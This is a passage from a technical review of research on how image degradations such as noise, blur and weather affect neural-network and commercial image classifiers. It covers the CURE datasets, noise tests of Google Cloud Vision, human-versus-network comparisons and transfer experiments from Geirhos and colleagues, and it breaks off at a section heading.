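Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built a far larger set in *CURE-TSR*, with 2,206,106 images of 14 kinds of traffic sign. They started with videos, some filmed on Belgian streets and some generated with a game engine. They applied 12 types of degradation to the videos at five levels each, using the film-effects program Adobe After Effects, and then cropped out the signs.

*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019), a follow-up, lists the settings for the street videos. The researchers chose the levels by eye. Level 1 was not supposed to affect how well a person could see the signs, and level 5 made small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. The table also shows how many fewer signs the two best systems from a 2017 competition found in the degraded videos, averaged over both systems and all five levels.

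| Degradation | How it was made, from level 1 to level 5 | Fall in signs found |
|---|---|---|
| Codec error | parts of the frame displaced in time, setting 0.1 to 0.5 | 93% |
| Overexposure | exposure setting 1 to 9 | 92% |
| Rain | up to 100,000 drawn drops and a bluish tint | 87% |
| Colour loss | repeated layers of a black-and-white filter | 82% |
| Haze | grey layer, 10% to 50% opaque, with smoothing | 79% |
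| Snow | up to 140,000 drawn flakes and a white glow | 72% |
| Dirty lens | pictures of dusty lenses laid over the frame | 71% |
| Gaussian blur | blurriness setting 5 to 25 | 70% |
| Noise | noise setting 20 to 71 | 62% |
| Lens blur | radius setting 2 to 10 | 45% |
| Underexposure | exposure setting −1 to −9 | 41% |
| Shadow | dark vertical bands, 15% to 75% opaque | 21% |

These are relative losses from a low starting point, since the two systems found on average only 18% of the signs in the clean videos. The order also depends a lot on one system's results. Without colour, the winning entry found no signs, while the runner-up found only 10% fewer than before. Temel and colleagues conclude that the winner relied heavily on colour.

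The original 2017 experiment was simpler, because the classifier received a cropped sign and only had to name it. Temel and colleagues trained seven basic classifiers, including a network with two convolutional layers, on 7,292 clean street images. They then tested the classifiers on 3,334 images for every type and level of degradation, or 200,040 in all. Codec error reduced accuracy by at least 30% at level 1 and at least 46% at level 5. Codec error can move the sign partly or wholly out of the crop, so some of those images no longer contained the sign. At their worst, both kinds of blur and overexposure reduced every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Underexposure reduced accuracy by a few per cent at most, because the software rescaled the brightness of each image before classifying it.

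Training on degraded signs had mixed results. Adding 3,080 degraded copies of street images already in the training set lowered average accuracy by 0.45%. Adding 3,080 degraded signs from the game engine raised accuracy in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and degradation. These images included every degradation except haze, yet accuracy on haze rose by 2.2 points on average, slightly more than the average gain on the other 11.

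Temel and colleagues attribute this improvement to similarity between the degradations, because their haze effect includes smoothing and a change of exposure. But the game-engine images also added new angles and lighting, and they did not test clean game-engine images alone. If accuracy improved as much on haze as on the degradations in the training data, much of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of images.

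### Objects

For *CURE-OR*, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2018) photographed 100 household objects, toys and other items with five cameras, against five backgrounds and from five sides, producing 12,500 photographs. The dataset includes each photograph in colour and in grey, and each of these in one clean and 39 degraded versions, for a total of 1,000,000 images.

The degraded versions cover underexposure, overexposure, blur, contrast change, salt-and-pepper noise, two kinds of lens dirt and resizing. Each has five levels except resizing, which has four. They were made with ordinary Python image libraries, so other researchers could apply similar changes to new photographs more easily than they could apply the film effects. Three people set the levels while looking at a 65-inch television. At level 1 they could see the change but still recognise the object easily. At level 5 the object was hardly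 recognisable, or a stronger setting no longer made a visible difference. The levels in between were evenly spaced.

The team sent 230,000 images each to Amazon's and Microsoft's recognition services. For each service, they chose 23 objects that it often recognised in clean photographs. Across all these colour images, clean and degraded, top-5 accuracy was 25.8% for Amazon and 5.7% for Microsoft. Blur, salt-and-pepper noise and one kind of lens dirt reduced accuracy to below 1% for Amazon and below 0.1% for Microsoft. Resizing reduced accuracy the least.

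The averages are low partly because of the objects themselves, not just the degradation. Microsoft's service scored 1.8% on the full set of 100, and Temel and colleagues note that it failed on most of the remaining 77 objects even in clean photographs. The drop in accuracy from clean to degraded images is therefore better evidence of the effect of image quality than the averages are.

### Already a benchmark in form

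A fixed list of degradations, each applied at graded levels, gives every system the same tests. CURE-TSR used this design in December 2017, with 12 types of degradation at five levels; ImageNet-C later used 15 types at five levels. The source videos for CURE-TSR had also served in a public competition, and *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018) records that entrants could not use the test videos to develop their systems. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite the CURE sets among the earlier work on degraded images, but CURE-OR appeared in October 2018, three months after the first version of ImageNet-C, so it was a parallel effort.

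Neither set suited general use. Fourteen signs or 100 objects are too few to evaluate a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, and a network trained on ImageNet could not be tested on the traffic signs without retraining. The film effects were also hard to reuse, because Temel and colleagues applied them to whole videos, placed the haze by hand, and could not apply the same process directly to new sign images. The training and test portions of the street videos contained the same 12 degradations, so a good score could reflect training on those particular effects. For CURE-OR, each commercial service uses its own labels, so the researchers had to decide which ones counted as correct, for example whether "drink" was a right answer for a bottle of cola.

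### Google's Cloud Vision service

Cloud Vision is a paid service that returns a list of labels for any picture a customer sends. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested it through its demonstration website on 7 April 2017. They added impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, to each picture, starting at 5% and increasing it in steps of 5 percentage points until no label was related to the original.

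Changing the service's label took 14.25% noise on average over 100 ImageNet pictures, and 35% was always enough. The service labelled a teapot "biology" at 10% noise and an aeroplane "bird" at 20%. It stopped detecting faces at a higher average level, 23.8% over 40 portraits. Gaussian noise had a similar effect, though the paper gives no figures for it.

According to their formula, Hosseini and colleagues drew the noise separately for the red, green and blue values of each pixel. At 14.25% noise, about 37% of the pixels therefore had at least one wrong value (1 − 0.8575³). At 35% noise, the share is 73%.

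Filtering the noise out beforehand restored most of the original labels. Impulse noise is unusually easy to remove, because a damaged value is exactly 0 or 255 and the neighbouring values are mostly intact. In a picture of a gazelle with 10% noise, the filter reduced the typical error to about 6 grey levels, and the service again returned "gazelle" with 91% confidence. After filtering, the service also detected faces again and read the text in a picture of printed words. For Gaussian noise, a smoothing filter also restored most of the original labels. The paper does not report the share of labels recovered or whether filtering harms clean pictures.

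The percentages describe a system that no longer runs. According to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, Google updated the label model on 21 June 2017, less than three months after the test, replaced it in December 2020 and introduced another in August 2024. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, found that noise still misled Google's service two years after the test. By 2021 its face detector coped with noise better than Amazon's and Microsoft's. Dooley and colleagues suggest that Google may have started filtering pictures before analysing them, though they could not check this from outside.

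Customers may not notice such changes. For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues repeatedly sent the same pictures to Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. One of the three companies, which they do not name, changed its top label for 16% of the pictures in one collection and 6% in another without notifying users.

### Commercial systems and incompatible scales

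The tests of Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed that image quality affected products already in use. They also showed a limit of fine-tuning, the remedy in the earlier studies. Customers of a closed service cannot fine-tune its network and can only clean up their pictures before sending them. Such cleaning worked for impulse noise, but blur is much harder to undo.

How much degradation a system tolerates is difficult to compare across these studies, because each group built its own scale.

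| Study | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Karahan and colleagues, faces | Gaussian, σ = 10 to 50 | Gaussian, σ = 1 to 5 |
| Grm and colleagues, faces | Gaussian, σ = 20 to 200; impulse, 2% to 50% of pixels | Gaussian, σ = 2 to 20 |
| Temel and colleagues, signs | film-effect setting, 20 to 71 | film-effect settings, 2 to 10 and 5 to 25 |
| Temel and colleagues, objects | impulse, five levels set by eye | Gaussian, five levels set by eye |
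| Hosseini and colleagues, Google | impulse, 5% to 35% of colour values | none |

Even the same noise percentage can affect different shares of an image's pixels. Grm and colleagues turned whole pixels black or white, so their 14% noise left 86% of the pixels untouched, while the same percentage left 63% untouched in the test of Google's service. Levels set by eye can be very unevenly spaced. The traffic-sign noise setting rises by 20 from level 1 to level 2 but only from 70 to 71 between levels 4 and 5.

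In CURE-OR, peak signal-to-noise ratio tracked the services' accuracy fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.92. But Temel and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for each degradation, so the results do not show whether the ratio works as a common scale, with blur and noise at the same ratio reducing accuracy equally.

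## People and networks tested on the same degraded images (2017–2018)

Fine-tuning is one way to check whether a degraded photograph still contains enough information to name the object, and asking people is another. If people can still name the object, the information is there. Human accuracy gives only a minimum for how much information remains, because a network trained on noisy images could use faint patterns that people miss.

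Dodge and Karam had not tested human viewers in 2016, but they ran two tests with them in 2017. A group at the University of Tübingen began a longer series of human tests the same year.

### Dog breeds, with unlimited time

For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to tell apart ten dog breeds from ImageNet. The participants first looked through 25 clean photographs of each breed, which they could consult again during the test. There was no time limit on each answer.

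The test used 200 other photographs, half of them blurred (σ from 2 to 10 pixels) and half noisy (σ from 40 to 200). The maximum noise was twice that of 2016 because people in a preliminary test still did well at σ = 100. Dodge and Karam ran the same test on VGG-16, a later version of GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet. They fine-tuned one copy of each network on noisy images and another on blurred images.

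Dodge and Karam found that people and networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs. People scored 92.9%, excluding one participant who scored 8%. On degraded photographs, people were much more accurate than the networks, including the fine-tuned ones. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost accuracy faster under noise.

People's lead over the fine-tuned networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because those networks had only 250 training photographs. Vasiljevic and colleagues had used 1.28 million photographs and recovered most of the accuracy lost to blur.

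The test procedure may also have favoured people. Each photograph appeared first at its highest severity and came back later at a lower one only if the answer was wrong. A correct answer counted for all the lower severities. This order kept participants from relying on their memory of a clearer version, but it gave them several tries. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five tries. The networks also got several tries, but a network that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing. The comparison is fairest at the highest severity, where people and networks both had one try.

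Dodge and Karam also counted how often people and networks mistook each breed for each of the others. They found no significant correlation between the two sets of mistakes, and suggested that people and networks may represent images differently. But each network classified 100 photographs per setting, so even an error rate of 50% gives only 50 mistakes across 90 possible confusions. With so few mistakes, the correlation could be low even if people and networks tended to make the same ones.

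### A tenth of a second

In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) showed people each picture for only 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement. They limited the time because people can otherwise study a picture piece by piece, while a network processes it once. They wanted to test what people can recognise from the overall impression, or "gist", without higher-level processes such as moving the eyes to inspect details.

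In the October study, eight people took this test in a laboratory. The classes were easy Caltech101 categories, such as butterfly, flamingo and llama, and the noise and blur had the same maximum settings as before. People scored 99.3% on clean images. Under noise and blur, they were again far more accurate than networks trained on clean images. But networks fine-tuned on the matching degradation came close to human accuracy at most settings, and people were clearly more accurate only at the highest severities.

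In this easier task, most of the gap between people and networks came from the networks' lack of training on degraded images. Dodge and Karam warned that the classes may have been too easy for a fair test, since colour alone might identify some of the animals.

The short display was better at ruling out eye movements than other later processing, because the brain can continue to process an image after it disappears. A plain screen with a fixation cross followed each picture. The Tübingen group instead showed a second image immediately after each picture to try to prevent this continued processing.

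### Sixteen everyday categories

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested students in a dark room with a calibrated screen and a chin rest. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise for another 200 milliseconds. The student then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The mask limits feedback signals from later areas of the brain to earlier ones. The networks in the study, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, pass signals only forwards.

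Three to five students took part in each experiment, for a total of 39,680 trials. The experiments covered greyscale, contrast loss, uniform noise and eidolons, which are images that a program distorts by displacing their parts. The noise experiment, which used only greyscale images at 30% contrast, showed the clearest difference between people and networks.

| Top-1 accuracy | No noise | Noise width 0.1 |
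|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

Because of the low contrast, a noise width of 0.1 hides an object about as much as Gaussian noise with σ = 49 would at full contrast. That σ is near the middle of Dodge and Karam's 2016 range. People's accuracy fell to 45.6% only at a width of 0.35. The networks fell to about that accuracy at widths between 0.06 and 0.10, so people tolerated roughly four to six times as much noise.

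The gap between people and networks was smaller for other changes to the images. Removing colour lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.8 points on average and people's by 1.9 points, though the drop for people was not significant. When contrast was reduced, people outperformed AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not VGG-16.

### One answer for almost every picture

The networks also failed in a different way from people. As the noise grew stronger, they gave the same answer to more and more of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured this by response entropy,

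H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of all answers that name category k. If someone uses all 16 categories equally often, H is 4 bits. If they always give the same answer, it is zero. The entropy that Vasiljevic and colleagues used measures how unsure a network is about one image, whereas response entropy measures how varied its answers are over many images.

At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet classified 92% of the images as "bottle", a response entropy of at most 0.7 bits. GoogLeNet classified 86% as "bottle", and VGG-16 classified 62.5% as "dog". People still spread their answers fairly evenly. Dodge and Karam found the same concentration of network responses in both of their 2017 studies, and fine-tuning on the degradation reduced it.

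The networks' most frequent answers did not match the category frequencies in the training data, as sensible guesses might have, and they changed with the type of degradation. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that a 152-layer ResNet answered "bottle" under strong noise but "dog" or "bird" under another distortion. The 2017 paper suggests, without testing the idea, that networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. A simpler possibility is that strong noise activates much the same filters in every picture, so the later layers receive similar input whatever the picture shows.

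Always choosing the top-scoring class does not fully explain the collapse. In the 2018 study, the researchers instead picked a 50-layer ResNet's answers at random in proportion to its class scores, and flattened the scores until the answers were as varied as people's. With this method, the network's accuracy at a noise width of 0.1 was below 10%, compared with 75% for people.

A network's confidence was also an unreliable sign of whether an image was degraded. Vasiljevic and colleagues had hoped that a system could detect a blurred image by its own low confidence. In the 2018 tests, Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks generally became less confident as the images got worse, but all three became more confident again at some of the higher severities of uniform noise and eidolon distortion. The 152-layer ResNet also did so under strong blur.

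Multimodal models still often answer when they can see very little. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred the pictures in 12 question-answering tests and found that three open models often kept the answer they had given for the sharp picture. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, one accuracy figure fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. A model could produce this pattern by giving the same answer for every blurred picture. If that answer is "no", its unchanged answers are the ones that were already "no", and most of those were right.

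### How JPEG files distorted the contrast test

The researchers first ran the contrast experiment with images saved as JPEG, the format ImageNet uses. They then repeated the experiment with PNG, which is lossless. Accuracy averaged over all contrast levels rose by 8.8 points for VGG-16, 3.3 for GoogLeNet and 1.6 for AlexNet. For noise, greyscale and eidolons, the file format made no notable difference.

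Geirhos and colleagues attribute the effect to compression artefacts. Low contrast makes these artefacts worse because JPEG compression rounds small coefficients to zero. Reducing contrast to 5%, for example, shrinks a coefficient of 100 to 5, which an encoder with a step size of 16 rounds to zero. The JPEG images had therefore lost detail as well as contrast.

Three of the original participants repeated the experiment with PNG files, and their accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Practice may explain some of the gain, since they had seen the same pictures about six months earlier. The JPEG files had exaggerated people's advantage over VGG-16 by about six points. With PNG files, VGG-16 was more accurate than people at 1% and 3% contrast.

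### Twelve kinds of image change

The 2018 paper extended the experiments to 12 kinds of change and 82,880 trials, including the 39,680 from 2017. Each new experiment had six participants. The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and the 152-layer ResNet, all pre-trained. The last column gives people's accuracy at a middle setting, if Geirhos and colleagues reported it.

| Change | What it does | People's lead | People's accuracy |
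|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | removes colour | about none | 86.6% |
| False colour | replaces each colour with its opposite | about none | – |
| Contrast loss | blends the image with grey | small | 47.6% (5% contrast) |
| Power equalisation | gives every image the same average mix of coarse and fine patterns | small | – |
| Phase noise | shifts the image's wave patterns at random | small | 57.4% (up to 90°) |
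| Uniform noise | adds a random amount to each pixel | large | 45.6% (width 0.35) |
| Low-pass filter | applies Gaussian blur | large | 49.8% (σ = 7 pixels) |
| High-pass filter | keeps only fine detail | large | 48.5% (σ = 0.7 pixels) |
| Rotation | turns the image by 90°, 180° or 270° | large | 78.5% (90°) |
| Eidolon I, II and III | displaces parts of the image, with three degrees of local order | large | – |

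Rotation does not lower image quality, so it is not a degradation in the sense used here. Among the ordinary degradations, people were much more accurate than the networks under noise and blur, and slightly more accurate under contrast loss. Noise and blur also hurt Dodge and Karam's networks most in 2016. Much of that loss in accuracy therefore came from the networks' failure to use information still in the images.

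### Was the comparison fair?

Each experiment had only three to six participants, and one of them was an author of the study. But each person completed at least 1,120 trials per experiment. In the noise experiment, five people together gave 800 answers at each severity, so the standard error is below two points, far smaller than the 31-point lead people had over VGG-16 at a noise width of 0.1. The group later defended testing a few people intensively on the grounds that researchers can control the screen, the viewing distance and the timing in a laboratory but not online. However, the participants were all students aged 19 to 28, so the results are weak evidence of how much people in general differ.

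People saw each image only briefly, which put them at a disadvantage. This cannot explain why they outperformed the networks on degraded images, but it casts doubt on the networks' lead on clean ones. The networks also had an advantage on clean images because they had already trained on clean versions of the test pictures, which came from ImageNet's training set.

Claims that networks beat people on clean images rested on thin evidence. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, points out that the usual human figure for ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, came from one person who labelled 1,500 images. A second person labelled 258 and had an error of 12%. Ho-Phuoc had 60 students classify the clean CIFAR-10 test images with no time limit. Their average accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 97.0% for the best network.

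The first experiments favoured people, who saw images 256 pixels wide while the networks received only the central 224 pixels, about 77% of the area. For the six newer experiments, Geirhos and colleagues gave people and networks the same images and made the mask stronger. People were still much more accurate under blur, high-pass filtering and rotation.

Converting a network's 1,000 classes into 16 categories could also have affected the result. In 2018, the researchers added up the softmax values of all the classes in each category. This favours categories with many classes, such as dog, which contains over a hundred of the 227 ImageNet classes that belong to the 16 categories. If a network spread its confidence evenly over the 227 classes, the output would always be "dog". In 2021, the group averaged the values instead, which removes the advantage and, by their derivation, is the best rule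 when all 16 categories are equally common. Adding up the values may have caused some of the "dog" answers, but it can't explain why the 152-layer ResNet classified images as "bottle".

The most serious objection is that people have seen fog, darkness and blur all their lives, whereas the pre-trained networks had been trained mostly on good photographs. Dodge and Karam raised this in October 2017, arguing that the Tübingen group should have fine-tuned its networks. In its 2018 paper, the group did train networks on degraded images, and they surpassed people on the degradation they had been trained on.

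Geirhos and colleagues had already replied to this objection by testing eidolons, distorted images of a kind that hardly anyone has seen outside a laboratory. At a moderate setting, people recognised 75.3% of them, while the three networks averaged 38.3%. If people's advantage came only from familiarity with particular degradations, it should have disappeared in this test.

The reply is good but not conclusive, because the program's designers meant eidolons to resemble what people see at the edge of their vision. If they succeeded, everyone has lifelong experience of something like them. Rotation has a similar problem, since people often see knives, bottles and keyboards from unusual angles.

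Later research with children gives stronger evidence against the idea that people are more robust than networks simply because they have more experience. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and found that they already coped well with distorted images. It also estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives, and concluded that they needed relatively little data, compared with various networks, to become robust.

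The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks in a way that imitated the development of human vision. As blur increased, these networks' accuracy roughly followed the human curve, while an ordinary network's dropped sharply. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, they were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks. This result is compatible with the 2022 study, because the children in that study had already been through infancy, when vision is naturally blurred.

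### Larger models catch up in accuracy

In 2021, the Tübingen group repeated its comparison with 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues). The study used 85,120 trials from 90 participants. About four fifths of the trials were new, and the rest came from the group's earlier experiments. They covered the 12 earlier kinds of change and five other sets, including sketches and silhouettes. Unlike in 2018, several people saw the same pictures, so the researchers could check whether people and models failed on the same images.

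They measured this by error consistency,

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e),

where a is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table gives averages over all 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
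|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The large transformer and Noisy Student, a convolutional network, were more accurate on average than people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds. More training data improved accuracy more than any design change. People remained more robust than the models under only one of the 12 earlier image changes, blur.

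More accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 image sets, including blurred images, sketches and silhouettes. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate model, but its error consistency with humans was about the same as AlexNet's. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text from the web, had the highest error consistency.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable such scores are in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of outcomes that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, with the rest left to chance. CLIP's score of 0.281 is therefore roughly what a model would get by copying 28% of people's successes and failures.

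A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. If a person is right on 80% of the images and a network on 40%, κ is at most 0.29, even if the person gets every image right that the network does. Some of the apparent difference between people and weak networks is therefore just a difference in accuracy. The 2017 study had avoided this problem by comparing errors at noise levels where people and networks were about equally accurate, and the errors still diverged as the noise increased. Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals. The general difference between people and models remained, but many differences between models were too small to be reliable.

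### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers still use the Tübingen data. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reanalyses the 2018 trials, and *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compares the group's human data with 18 pre-trained networks. The laboratory also hosted the human tests for *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark.

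Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the 2021 data to put different degradations on a common scale. For each type and severity, they converted people's accuracies to log-odds and calculated how far these fell below the clean-image level, in units of the normal variation between people on clean images. A blur setting and a noise setting with the same score are then equally hard for people. The scale makes severity levels comparable across studies, where one study's noise level 3 may be much harder than another's, but it requires testing people on every setting first.

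People's mistakes depended more on how hard a setting was than on the type of degradation. Models that combine vision and language made the errors most like people's across moderate and hard settings. Convolutional networks ranked above transformers on this measure at one of these difficulty levels and below them at the other. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

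Training against adversarial examples has mixed effects on how closely networks resemble people. In the 2021 tests, networks with stronger training of this kind coped worse with ordinary degradations. But they relied more on shape, as people do, and their error consistency with people rose from 0.178 without the training to 0.240 with the strongest. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four newer adversarially trained networks with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. The networks predicted an individual's choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted them with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. On images designed to make other models disagree, the networks did better than chance but still worse than the human majority.

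## Training on one degradation and testing on the others (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018)

The networks that did so much worse than people had been trained mostly on good photographs. Later in the same study, Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks on degraded images and tested each one on degradations missing from its training. In 2017, Dodge and Karam had found almost no transfer between noise and blur, but that result may not hold for other degradations. The new experiment used nine kinds of image.

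### Twenty networks

All twenty networks were 50-layer ResNets with 16 outputs, one for each everyday category in the human experiments. They started from random weights and trained on the ImageNet photographs in those 16 categories, about a fifth of the full set. Software degraded each photograph during training, at a severity chosen at random from the levels used in testing.

The nine kinds of image were colour photographs, greyscale photographs, and greyscale photographs altered in one of seven ways: contrast loss, Gaussian blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise, rotation, uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues left out eidolons because the software that generated them was too slow for training.

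Nine networks, A1 to A9, each trained on one kind of image for 100 passes through the data. B1 to B8 trained for 200 passes on an even mixture of uniform noise and one other kind, and B9 trained for 200 passes on uniform noise alone. The last two, C1 and C2, trained for 200 passes on eight of the nine kinds, with uniform noise left out for C1 and salt-and-pepper noise left out for C2.

### The transfer matrix

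The table shows part of the transfer matrix. Each row is a network, named after the images it was trained on, and each column is a test at a middle severity: 5% contrast, blur of 7 pixels, a high-pass filter of 0.7 pixels, phase shifts of up to 90 degrees, uniform noise of width 0.35, and salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Accuracy (%) | Greyscale | Low contrast | Blur | High-pass | Phase noise | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper |
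|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.6 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 57.4 | 45.6 | – |
| Colour | 87.8 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 23.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Greyscale | 95.6 | 14.2 | 24.7 | 16.1 | 28.3 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Contrast loss | 94.1 | 89.4 | 29.9 | 16.4 | 31.2 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Blur | 93.2 | 39.8 | 92.6 | 11.9 | 46.6 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| High-pass | 86.2 | 19.6 | 11.7 | 78.4 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Uniform noise | 9.8 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
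| Salt-and-pepper | 10.3 | 28.6 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| All but uniform | 94.8 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.9 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| All but salt-and-pepper | 95.1 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 74.9 | 82.6 | 71.5 | 13.6 |

Every network trained on a single kind of image was more accurate than people on that kind, by 8 points on colour photographs and by 43 on blur. Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks, which had far fewer training photographs, had not outperformed people at recognising dog breeds. Training on a degradation also stopped the networks from giving the same answer to nearly every picture. Their answers were spread almost as evenly over the 16 categories as people's, even at severities where the networks were often wrong.

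Networks trained on one degradation mostly did badly on the others. The most striking failure was between the two kinds of noise. The network trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is chance, and the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise. The two look much alike to a person and are about equally strong at these settings, with a root-mean-square change of 0.20 for uniform noise and roughly 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise on the 0–1 scale.

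Training on one degradation sometimes improved accuracy on another. The network trained on greyscale photographs is the best baseline, because the degraded images were grey too. Compared with it, training on blur raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 14.2% to 39.8% and on phase noise from 28.3% to 46.6%. Training on high-pass images lowered accuracy on blur from 24.7% to 11.7%, and training on blur lowered accuracy on high-pass images from 16.1% to 11.9%. These drops make sense, because blur leaves only coarse structure and a high-pass filter leaves only fine detail.

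The two broadly trained networks did about as well as the specialists on most of the kinds of degradation they had trained on, although each kind made up only an eighth of their training images. Even over 200 passes, they trained on a quarter as many images of each kind as a specialist did. One network can therefore learn many degradations at once, as Dodge and Karam's joint training had suggested for noise and blur. But on the noise left out of their training, the two networks scored 11.0% and 13.6%, compared with about 80% for a specialist.

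Geirhos and colleagues concluded that adding degraded images to the training data may not be enough to make networks robust. The number of possible degradations is unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them.

### Longer training and very strong noise

The networks trained on uniform noise plus another kind of image were more accurate than those trained on only one kind, on the degradations they were trained on and on a few others. For example, accuracy on high-pass images rose from 78.4% to 87.2% when the training included uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues warn that longer training may account for most of the improvement. The network trained on uniform noise alone scored 80.3% on that noise after 100 passes and 89.8% after 200.

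A comparison within the matrix avoids part of this problem. A network that spent half of its 200 passes on uniform noise was trained on as many noisy images as the specialist was in 100 passes. The eight such networks scored between 82.5% and 85.4% on uniform noise, slightly above the specialist's 80.3%. Adding a second kind of image did not reduce accuracy on uniform noise, though the small gain may have come from the longer schedule, with its later cuts in the learning rate.

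Longer training did nothing for transfer between the noises. After 200 passes on uniform noise, accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise was still 6.2%.

The strength of the noise is a more serious complication. The researchers again cut each photograph's contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise and, according to the supplement, did the same for salt-and-pepper noise. At full contrast, the test width of 0.35 would correspond to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.35/(0.3 · √3) = 0.67, or 172 grey levels. This "middle" severity was well above the strongest noise in Dodge and Karam's 2016 study (σ = 100), so failure at that level does not rule out transfer between milder noises.

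The low contrast also explains why the two noise specialists scored only about 10% on clean greyscale photographs, even though these are the easiest images in the test. One in eight of their training images had no noise, but even those had only 30% contrast, so the specialists had never trained on a full-contrast photograph. Their failure on rotated or high-pass images is therefore weak evidence about the effects of noise training, since they could not recognise an ordinary upright photograph either. Training at low contrast also explains why they did better than networks trained on clean images when tested at 5% contrast.

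Networks trained on both noisy and clean photographs allow a fairer test. The table compares the network trained on greyscale photographs alone with the one trained on greyscale photographs and photographs with added uniform noise.

| Test | Greyscale only, 100 passes | Greyscale and uniform noise, 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Low contrast | 14.2% | 51.7% |
| Blur | 24.7% | 22.8% |
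| High-pass | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Phase noise | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| Rotation | 43.3% | 41.9% |
| Uniform noise | 7.3% | 83.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 6.4% | 6.1% |

When the training set also includes clean images, training on noise no longer causes a large drop in accuracy on other images. It greatly improves accuracy on low-contrast images, almost certainly because the noisy training images also had low contrast. Accuracy on blur, high-pass images, phase noise and rotation changes by no more than about three points. Accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise stays at chance, so a lack of clean training images does not explain why training on one noise fails to help with the other.

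Networks may learn different solutions for the two kinds of noise. At 30% contrast, every undamaged pixel has a value between 0.35 and 0.65, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a fifth of the pixels pure black or white. A network could learn to ignore those extremes and rely on the rest. That would not work for uniform noise of width 0.35, which alters nearly every pixel without pushing any past black or white, so the network has to average over many pixels. This would explain why training on salt-and-pepper noise does not help with uniform noise. It is harder to explain why training on uniform noise does not help with salt-and-pepper noise, because averaging should reduce that noise too.

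### Noise training that does transfer

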